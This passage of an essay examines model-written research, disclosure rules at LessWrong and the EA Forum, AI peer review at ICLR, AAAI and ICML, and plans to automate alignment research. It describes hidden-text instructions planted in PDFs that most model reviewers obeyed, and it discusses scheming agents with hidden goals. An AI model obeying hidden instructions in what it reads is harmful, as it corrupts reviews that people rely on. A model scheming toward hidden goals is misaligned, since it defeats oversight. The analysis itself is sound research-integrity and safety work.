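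The third case is a result that a model found and a person wrote up. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes an extreme example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a four-page announcement that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The formal proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Reading it at one line per second without sleep would take 197 days, so nobody can vouch for the proof by having read it. But Alpöge can vouch that Lean accepts it and that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, and other people can check both.

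An alignment researcher who writes up an agent's discovery usually has no one to check it for her. If she has rerun the method, she can honestly say that it raised a score. But if she adds that it works because the model learned to correct falsehoods, she may be presenting the agent's guess as her own opinion. She can avoid this by saying which claims she checked herself and which she took from the agent.

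The last case is a paper signed by a model. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that in February 2026 four physicists posted a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. A paper signed only by a model would pass the weaker test, because it wouldn't mislead anyone about a person's beliefs, but readers would have nobody to hold responsible. They could question the model, but a fresh copy would know nothing about the research unless someone gave it the records. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics in not accepting AI tools as authors, because the tools can't take responsibility for the work.

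The weaker argument therefore supports honest labelling, not a ban. Making sure that somebody can answer for a result is a separate requirement.

### Rules at LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong adopted its first policy on model-written text in 2025. Established users could write with a model's help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They couldn't include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and they had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later conceded that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

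Under the March 2026 replacement policy, authors must put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. The term includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Light editing by a model is exempt, and one moderator put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Software scores the text outside the blocks and automatically rejects posts above a threshold. The moderators lowered that threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users.

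The rule also exempts code, as well as facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help but put into their own words. The honesty team could therefore post its paper without a label, including the misleading 12%, as long as the three authors typed it themselves. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to protect readers from false impressions of what authors believe, not from errors. One commenter disagreed with this approach and thought it far more important to know which facts came from a model than which words did. Another replied that relying on a model's bad information is much like relying on a bad web page, and that in both cases the writer is at fault for not checking.

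Text with language "borrowed" from a model also doesn't count as human writing under the rule. A commenter asked whether this applied to a phrase he liked, "having reached equilibrium", which a model had used to describe an experience of his. The moderators said no, because they had meant whole phrases such as a chatbot's typical headings, not individual terms or useful concepts. A stricter rule would be unworkable, since people absorb vocabulary from every conversation. But the rule does little about shared framing, because it allows borrowed concepts, which, unlike headings, can change what a field studies.

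The 2025 policy's rules on AI agents remain in force. An agent may post only together with a person who puts in substantial work and vouches for the result. The one exception is for an agent that has information few people know and has thought carefully about whether publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, at first asked authors to disclose their use of models. People who had used a model only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Some low-effort posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. Such a claim is itself testimony, and an author can make it without any effort.

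In July 2026 the moderators switched to automatic labels. The detector Pangram scores each post, and the site either shows no label or labels the post "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little model text get no label. Authors can see their label while drafting and can dispute it. Readers then decide whether to read the post. Automatic labeling solves the problem of dishonest disclosures, but a label only indicates how much of the wording came from a model, not whether the author believes it.

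### Graded labels and automated research

Nanda objected to LessWrong's blocks because they treat text the same way even when the amount of human effort behind it differs greatly. He expected readers to take a block as a sign that the text wasn't worth their time, and said he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere if he had been required to put his most popular posts in one. He suggested that authors choose from a range of tags that show how much a model contributed.

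A moderator replied that a tag such as "50% AI written" wouldn't help, because readers still wouldn't know which half to believe. If they read "I was surprised by this result" in a post, they need to know whether anybody was surprised. Nanda then proposed a pledge that the author stands by the content as firmly as if they had written it all. The moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because he had seen even respected users misjudge their own posts. He offered instead to check individual posts before publication.

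Nanda's pledge seems better than a percentage because it addresses what the author believes, but it works only if breaking it has consequences. In a small field, a well-known researcher who can't explain their own sentence will lose some standing, while an anonymous newcomer has little to lose. This is a reason to treat the two differently, although doing so would make it harder for newcomers to be heard.

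Raemon, another moderator, thinks an author also vouches that each sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, and that an author who uses model text breaks that promise even when they agree with all of it. This worries him more than false first-person statements do. He would make the blocks look more like quotations.

Another objection is that the rule could shut out good automated alignment research. Someone who gets agents to produce a useful result must also persuade people to read text in a block they associate with spam. The people best at directing agents may not be well known. When a user raised this objection before the rule took effect, a moderator answered that LessWrong doesn't prohibit research done with models. The moderator also doubted that models could yet automate alignment research, and expected such work to come from AI companies first.

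The doubt now looks mistaken, at least for problems with a score to improve. The expectation has held up, since the two largest experiments came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, which don't need a forum to find readers. Outsiders do, but they can avoid the block by writing up the agents' results themselves. This takes time, but it also makes them work out which claims they are willing to defend. Rewriting the 1,601 short papers that agents wrote in the ten-fault study by hand would be impractical, but readers need those papers as records of what the agents tried, and a label doesn't make them less useful for that.

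### What polished prose used to show

Readers have also treated good writing as a less direct sign that somebody thought about a paper. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) studied whether this sign is still reliable, using about 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

To identify papers written with a model, the study applied the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to each abstract separately. Its examples of model text were older abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. A later paper counted as model-assisted if the estimated share of model text in its abstract was above 10%. The method is less reliable on single abstracts because each contains only a few sentences.

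Kusumegi and colleagues first asked whether authors produce more after they start using a model. They followed 505,350 researchers who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, and treated an author's first flagged paper as the point when they adopted a model. Compared with similar authors with no flagged papers, adopters increased their monthly output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

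Some of this increase may come from how the study identifies adopters. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts (an invented figure). An author with four papers then has a 19% chance of at least one false flag, and an author with twenty has a 64% chance. Comparing authors with their own earlier output controls for lasting differences between them, but not for a burst of productivity that triggers the first flag. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity. They also excluded machine learning, artificial intelligence and three related arXiv categories from this analysis, which leaves out most alignment papers.

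The increase was largest for people who probably write in a second language. For researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, it was 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two sites. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. A rule against model wording is therefore a much greater burden on some authors than on others. The EA Forum allows non-native speakers to have a model redraft a post, and under its original policy they were to add a note saying so.

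The next question was what complex writing indicates. The researchers measured it with a standard readability formula, turned around so that higher scores mean harder text:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

Adding five words to the average sentence raises the complexity score by about 5 points, and going from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables per word raises it by about 17. The score therefore mostly measures word length, which isn't what most people mean by good writing. Still, among papers without signs of model use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among model-assisted papers they were less likely to. The researchers found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and also when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

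Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language often disguises weak research. But the referees can't have been completely fooled, since they gave those papers lower scores. They may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot. A safer conclusion is that a reader who doesn't know how a paper was written can no longer learn much from its style. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would cancel some of the benefit to people outside the English-speaking world.

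The last part of the study is more encouraging. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, and Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits to arXiv to compare visitors from Bing with visitors from Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often, and the works they opened were about two months newer. The researchers also analyzed 101.6 million citations and found that after adopting a language model, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the increase wasn't significant on SSRN. The works they cited were 0.38 years newer on average and had 2.34% less citation impact.

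These last two results may partly overlap, because newer works have had less time to collect citations. But they are evidence against the fear that models send everyone to the same famous papers. They don't rule out shared framing, since forty teams could cite forty different sources for the same idea of honesty. The data end in June 2024, before research agents were common.

### Authorship in mathematics

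Mathematicians are having the same argument about a much larger body of model-made work. The share of new mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April*). These figures count disclosures, so they could rise because more people use models or because more people disclose it.

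Some mathematicians want disclosures that describe what the model did. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures, and his own is a good example. It says that he wrote all the text himself and used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, to supply words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, similarly proposes disclosure by function, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. Disclosures like these would suit alignment research well. "An agent wrote the grading script, and none of us read the raw answers" is far more useful to a reader than "Partly AI-written".

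Mathematicians disagree more about whether an AI system can be an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for people. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities published it (Leiden University, 2026). Several mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof can deserve authorship. *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration but describes its position on authorship as a political statement that doesn't follow from the concept of an author.

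A company can also be listed as a paper's author. *Authorship in the AI Age* reports that the technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem names only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof when the whole company had contributed.

The declaration assumes that the people who take credit for a result also take responsibility for it. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, gives an example where credit and responsibility belong to different parties. Liam Price prompted GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved Erdős problem 1196, and several experts verified the answer. If credit goes to whoever had the idea, the model has a claim to it. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, proposes that an author is the person who can answer for the text. By that definition,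 the experts have a better claim to authorship than Price, unless he can also explain the proof.

Mathematicians can argue mostly about credit because anyone can check a formal proof by running a proof checker. Alignment researchers can rarely check results this way, so it matters more who takes responsibility for them. A company that signs a paper takes some responsibility, since it can answer questions and has a reputation to lose. But if the paper claims that the company's own model is safe, readers will want to know which person looked at the data and whether that person was convinced.

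Asking people directly about their work may be more effective than any rule about names. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematics departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination in hiring, and not treat papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Alignment researchers could likewise question people about important results. A few minutes of questions about the 240 refusals would probably show whether anyone on the honesty team had thought about them.

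## Language models as peer reviewers

In peer review, referees are supposed to ask authors questions like these before anyone relies on the results. They read a paper, list its weaknesses and advise whether to accept it. But many referees now hand some or all of that work to a language model, so whether anyone asks about the 240 refusals may depend on whether the model's output mentions them.

### Where alignment work gets reviewed

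Many alignment papers go to the large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Several referees score each paper, and an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, weighs their reviews. Most of the figures below come from ICLR because it has the fullest public record. It publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and reveals the authors' names after it decides which to accept. The figures cover machine learning in general, since nobody seems to have counted the reviews of alignment papers separately.

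Workshops review papers quickly and often keep the reviews private. Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have no referees, but their comments are public and stay attached to the post. Nobody has to comment, though, so a post without criticism may be sound or may just have had no careful readers. Review inside AI companies usually leaves no public record. If a company reports that colleagues reviewed an experiment, outsiders can't tell whether someone spent a week examining the data or asked a model for objections.

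### A fifth of the reviews at ICLR

In November 2025 the detection company Pangram scanned the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that models wrote 15,899 of them entirely, and that more than half showed some sign of model use. Pangram sells detectors, but false positives can't explain the result, because the same detector labeled none of the reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. Only 9% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 were more than half model-written, so reviewers seem to have had models write for them more often than authors did.

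Several estimates are older. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran GPTZero on ICLR 2024 reviews and subtracted its false-positive rate on reviews from earlier years. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained their own detector on human reviews from 2021 and imitations by a DeepSeek model. They also cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues based on word frequencies.

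| Reviews | Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences substantially modified by a model | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Russo Latona and colleagues | Reviews written with a model's help | 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | Shen and Wang | Model-written reviews | 7.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | Shen and Wang | Model-written reviews | 20.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Entirely model-written reviews | 21% |
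| Nature Communications, 2025 | Shen and Wang | Model-written reviews | 12.3% |

The three estimates for ICLR 2024 differ partly because they count different things. For the same reason, the last two ICLR figures don't show that growth has stopped. Shen and Wang's series, which uses one detector throughout, nearly triples in a year.

### Slightly higher scores

A detector can't determine whether the referee or the model formed the opinion in a review, but Emi argues that this can be inferred from the scores. If referees used models only to word their own views, model-written reviews should give the same scores on average as other reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that model-written reviews gave an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for human-written reviews.

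Referees might use models more on certain kinds of paper, which would skew that comparison. Russo Latona and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing reviews of the same paper, and found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher. They also paired papers on similar topics that had the same human scores on all but one review, which was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Among borderline papers, those with the AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

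Neither study rules out the possibility that referees who use models differ from those who don't. A referee with no time to read a paper may be more likely to use a model and less willing to argue for rejection. So the model may not cause all of the inflation, although borderline papers benefit either way.

The effect is small compared with ordinary disagreement between referees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that NeurIPS twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But unlike random disagreement, which favours some weak papers and hurts others, inflation biases reviews in one direction and grows with the number of referees who use models.

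### A randomized trial at ICLR 2025

The strongest evidence on any use of models in reviewing comes from an experiment in which they advised referees. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of the roughly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. An hour after a referee submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could suggest improvements. It checked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Referees could ignore the suggestions, and neither the authors nor the area chair saw them.

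Of the referees who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This 17-point difference leaves out 3,521 of the 22,467 reviews randomly selected for suggestions, which received none, mostly because the system rated them good enough already. Even if none of those reviews were revised, the revision rate for the whole selected group was 22.4%, so the effect was at least 13 points.

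Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews whose referees had adopted most of the suggestions. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one 89 times. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a model can make reviews clearer. We can learn little from it about whether reviews catch more errors, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to add criticisms of its own. A referee who had overlooked the 240 refusals would have got help wording her other points, but not noticing the refusals.

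### One labelled model review per paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further. For its 2026 meeting, it gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled model-written review, in addition to at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It did not score papers or replace any human reviewers. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the computing.

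Authors, referees and chairs then rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated the model reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought the model reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points). About 54% found the model reviews useful and 20% didn't.

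Answering was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than referees and chairs. Among referees and chairs, about 47% agreed that the model had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed problems a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the model's review changed their view of the paper.

However, a survey can't show how many errors everyone missed. NeurIPS planned a stronger test for 2026, with referees randomly assigned to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The test should show whether area chairs rate reviews higher when referees use a model, though the area chairs may miss the same errors as the referees.

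### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by putting errors into papers and seeing which ones get caught. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous AAAI conference. The AAAI system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% when the same task was done with a single prompt. A busy referee who uploads a paper and asks for a review probably gets something closer to the lower figure.

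The choice of model can matter even more. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave three models a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

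All three models are now outdated, and newer ones would presumably do better. But both experiments used errors that a reader can find in the paper or its sources, and none that can be found only in the logs or raw data.

Neither test included human referees, so neither shows that models do better than people. Kim, Yoon and colleagues made that comparison by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, while the top-rated human referee of each paper scored 48%.

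The instructions helped the models here. The models could make at most five criticisms and had to quote evidence for each. The human referees made almost nine on average, and nobody had asked them to leave out small points. A referee's best five might well have matched the model's. Still, about a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human referee had mentioned, which is a good reason to use a model alongside human referees.

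The models also had weaknesses that the human referees didn't share, such as lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across several files, and exaggerating minor issues. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) describes a newer weakness in models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which draw many of their criticisms from deep in the appendix. A referee who copies these criticisms may conclude that a good paper is weak. But alignment papers sometimes need a close reading of the appendix, because that is where the ten-fault study reported the side effects of its fixes.

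### When the author used the same model

Authors increasingly ask a model to check a draft before they submit it. ICML reports that Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before the conference's 2026 deadline. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered its 2026 authors a similar service. If a referee then uses a similar model, that model may miss the same errors as the first.

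Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors. A model catches 90% of 80 ordinary errors and none of the other 20, which might include badly chosen denominators. A person catches 40% of both kinds. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Ordinary errors left | Errors the model can't see left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the authors' model check | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Then a review by the same model | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
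| Or instead a review by the person | 4.8 | 12 | 16.8 |

On a benchmark of errors that nobody has screened, the model would catch 72% and the person 40%. But after authors have used the model once to check their work, 28 of every 100 errors remain, and the model would catch only 7.2 of those, while the person would catch 11.2. Detection rates for planted errors are a poor guide to what a model reviewer adds to a paper that a model has already checked, because the planted errors haven't been through an earlier check.

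The studies of correlated errors found that models from different companies share many mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a reviewer from another company. Their reviews are also similar. In the study of Nature-family papers, criticisms from two different models matched in 21% of cases, compared with 3.1% for two human referees. These figures appear to count every pairing of one reviewer's criticism with one of the other's. If so, a model's criticism has on average about 0.9 matches in another model's review (0.21 × 4.2 criticisms), compared with about 0.3 for human referees (0.031 × 8.8). Part of the gap may come from the limit of five criticisms, which would push any reviewer towards the most obvious problems. Still, a panel of three models would probably provide much less variety than three people.

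None of this directly shows that a model misses more errors in papers it helped write. Researchers could test this by collecting errors that one model missed when checking papers and measuring how often the same model, a different model and a human referee catch them.

### Papers that models prefer

A model reviewer could also favour model-written papers because of how they read. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with 100 human papers and 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. The models ran no experiments and instead predicted the results. A DeepSeek reviewer accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

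That result is alarming, but bias isn't the only fault. A paper alone rarely reveals whether its experiments took place, and human referees might not have noticed either. To check the model reviewer's preference against human judgement, Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which it had most favoured the model-written paper. Human judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the model's 33%. However, choosing the most extreme pairs makes disagreement likely even if the reviewer is noisy rather than biased. A rewording test gives cleaner evidence of bias. After a model reworded 40% of the text in human papers while keeping the content, scores rose from 5.69 to 5.94, against an acceptance threshold of 6.

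Emi found that papers with more model-written text got lower scores at the real ICLR 2026. Both results could be true if human referees, who still wrote most of the reviews, saw that many of those papers were weak. The ICLR data are public, so someone could compare the scores from human and model-written reviews of the same paper and check whether the gap is wider for papers with more model-written text.

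If language models do prefer model-written text, they seem to prefer it regardless of which model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds a large preference shared across models and no detectable extra preference for their own output. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents reviewed 117 agent-written papers. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average, but each was about equally strict with every agent's papers, including its own. Barring models from reviewing their own papers would therefore do little to reduce this bias.

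Li and colleagues also report that human papers tended to get lower scores from the model when their abstracts used more words about risks, bias, attacks or limitations. Five human papers were never accepted, even after five rounds of revision. The evidence is thin, since it rests on keyword counts in a hundred papers and on models that are now old. But the finding would matter especially for alignment researchers, who write mostly about these topics, so the study would be worth repeating with current models.

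### Rules for referees

ICML 2026 adopted two policies to try to accommodate people who disagree about whether referees should use language models. Policy A banned the models, while Policy B let referees use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish a review. Authors could insist on Policy A only if they were willing to review under it themselves, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Referees were responsible for the whole review under both policies.

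To enforce Policy A, under which referees agreed not to use a model, ICML's organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that a model would read but people wouldn't see. The text was an instruction to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing a given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both was almost certainly written by a model. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers caught 795 such reviews by 506 referees. ICML rejected 497 papers because their nominated referees were among those caught.

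The organisers describe the 795 as about 1% of all reviews. But only reviews under Policy A could break the rule, so the violation rate among those reviews must be higher. The trick also catches only referees who upload the PDF and paste the answer without reading it closely. People learned of it early in the review period, and anyone who knew could remove the instruction.

The offence in the 795 reviews was breaking a promise, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the reviews were bad. But a review is also testimony, so an area chair who reads "I doubt the main result" needs to know whether a person doubts it.

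The enforcement also showed that hidden text can influence model reviewers. In the organisers' tests, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. An author could use the same method to ask for a favourable review, so any conference that relies on model reviews needs to remove hidden text from submissions first.

Other conferences have simpler rules. NeurIPS forbids referees from sharing submissions with models it hasn't approved. ICLR (2025) let referees for its 2026 conference use models if they disclosed this and took responsibility for the output, although a review written entirely by a model could still violate its code of ethics.

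### Limits on submissions

Conferences are also trying to reduce the number of papers that need reviewing. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, which will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026. It also allows new authors only one paper that has no author qualified to review. About a fifth of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author, and ICLR rejected a quarter of these before review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. The limit on new authors matters more for alignment, which attracts many people from outside machine learning, though they can avoid it by working with an experienced coauthor.

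STOC adopted stricter rules for 2027 because, as its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names from the start. Authors and referees may both use AI. Despite these rules, the public list had reached 1,665 submissions by November 2026, about twice as many as earlier editions drew.

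| Conference | Referees' use of models | Requirements for authors |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Banned or limited, depending on the policy | Each paper nominates a qualified referee |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Only approved models may see submissions | – |
| ICLR | Allowed with disclosure (2026) | At most 20 papers, and one without a qualified referee among its authors (2027) |
| STOC 2027 | Allowed | At most five papers, public and named, each with a video |

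Public submissions make it embarrassing to submit a paper that nobody has checked, but they also let referees see who wrote it, which could hurt unknown authors. ICLR reveals names only after the decision, which keeps most of the deterrent and avoids that harm. The video tests whether an author can explain the paper, although the author could read a script written by a model.

It is unclear whether any alignment venue has published rules for referees who use models. The interpretability workshop's screening and the rules at LessWrong and the EA Forum mainly cover what authors submit. Alignment venues, and companies that review their own work, could usefully require reviewers to state what they checked and how. A reviewer could honestly report "I recomputed the main result from the raw answers" or "a model read the paper and found no problems", but only the recomputation would have uncovered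 the 30%.

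## What the risks imply for plans to automate alignment research

AI companies plan to give agents more of alignment research, including much of the work of deciding whether the next model is safe. But a referee needs hours to recompute a result, and a company's agents can produce new results faster than its staff can recompute the old ones. Software can deal with most fabricated citations. It is less clear what would stop subtle errors, shared assumptions and claims nobody vouches for from adding up to a confident but wrong safety assessment.

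### One model helps assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a simplified version of the plan. A company starts with a model, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations. The company first checks that Agent 0 isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). People and many copies of Agent 0 then look for ways to align the next model, Agent 1, and collect evidence on whether it schemes. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment. If the result is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2. The hope is that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can always align it.

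People delegate more at each step. Early on, agents run experiments while people choose the targets and weigh the results. Later, agents also propose metrics and research directions and write more of the safety assessments. People then act more like a funding body judging the work it has paid for.

If Agent 1 is going to do research, people have to assess more than whether it has hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people must also be able to judge Agent 1's research well enough to assess Agent 2. The plan would also fail if Agent 1 were harmless but nobody could evaluate its work.

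OpenAI seems to be near the start of this process. In September 2026 it said that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision on alignment as well as deep learning. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early Claude Opus 4.8 was a small-scale trial of one step in this process, although the two models were about equally capable.

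### Why advocates want to automate

Carlsmith's main reason for automating alignment research is that if AI systems speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans", the humans will probably not finish before the systems become dangerous. The speed-up may have begun. A heavily redacted study by METR suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

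Carlsmith also thinks automation is the easier route. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could solve the whole problem directly could also solve it this way. People who couldn't solve it directly might still be able to build an MVP and have it do the remaining research.

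This is a good reason to aim for the MVP first, but it doesn't show that people would recognise one, because a model that falls a little short could look much the same. Carlsmith adds that an MVP doesn't require a full handover, because people could keep evaluating the research. They could then step in when they find a problem, but not when they miss one.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) sets a more modest target. Clymer wants agents that match human researchers, make an honest effort, and stay that way as their work becomes more complex. They don't need to be perfect. A developer should defer to them if they reach better conclusions than people would have otherwise.

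OpenAI gives similar reasons. It says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and that capable, aligned systems could help defend against dangerous ones. But it says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

The advocates are therefore less confident than the word "plan" suggests. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at success, but that the effort could plausibly fail because people can't evaluate the research well enough, don't deal with scheming, or don't invest enough time and money. Bowkis and colleagues focus on evaluation, and propose ways to make automation work rather than arguing against it.

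### How the plan could fail without sabotage

Their argument has four premises:

1. Assessing a model's safety involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Errors in those tasks will survive review, whether people or agents make them.
3. Agents' errors will be harder to find than people's.
4. Other fields discover such errors when something later goes wrong, but in alignment that could mean a catastrophe.

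If all four are true, a company could deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from a less dangerous failure, in which nobody finds a way to align the next model and everyone knows it. The company can then decide not to deploy the model, whereas a company that wrongly believes its model is safe has no reason to hold it back.

### Judgements that a safety assessment needs

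Bowkis and colleagues emphasise two tasks that are hard to supervise: judging what a result on an alignment proxy implies about behaviour that matters, and how much evidence overlapping results provide. They also mention steering the research, because a set of sound studies can leave out an important question.

An assessment probably can't avoid these tasks. A single experiment that settled whether a model was scheming would make most of the judgement unnecessary, but nobody has one. The evidence that people get these judgements systematically wrong is weaker. Physicists' belief in the aether is evidence that a whole field can be mistaken for decades, but not of how often alignment researchers misjudge a proxy or whether they tend to be too optimistic.

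In one suggestive example from the ten-fault study, the best fix for deception looked much better on the benchmarks than in the audit. The researchers discovered this by running another test, so they could correct their judgement. That may not be possible when the question is how a model will behave with opportunities it has never had.

### Errors that survive review

Mistakes found in published papers leave little doubt that errors survive ordinary review. Many go undetected only because nobody looks at the logs and code, which is a reason to give reviewers more time and access. Logs help less with fuzzy questions, such as whether a model's resistance to a pushy user over trivia is related to its honesty when lying would benefit it.

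Sensible reviewers will probably trust agents' work less at first because they know agents make mistakes. A company could give an agent's paper a tenth of the weight of a human's. It would then waste a lot of compute and learn slowly, but it wouldn't become overconfident, so poor research may cause delay more often than disaster. However, a fixed discount doesn't protect against mistakes that many papers share, as the calculation below shows.

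### Whether agents' errors are harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this. Two of them, optimisation pressure and alien mistakes, came up earlier in the discussion of subtle errors. Agents may also share more mistakes with each other than people do, because they have the same weights and training data. They will produce far more work, so reviewers will have to hurry. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that no human can follow.

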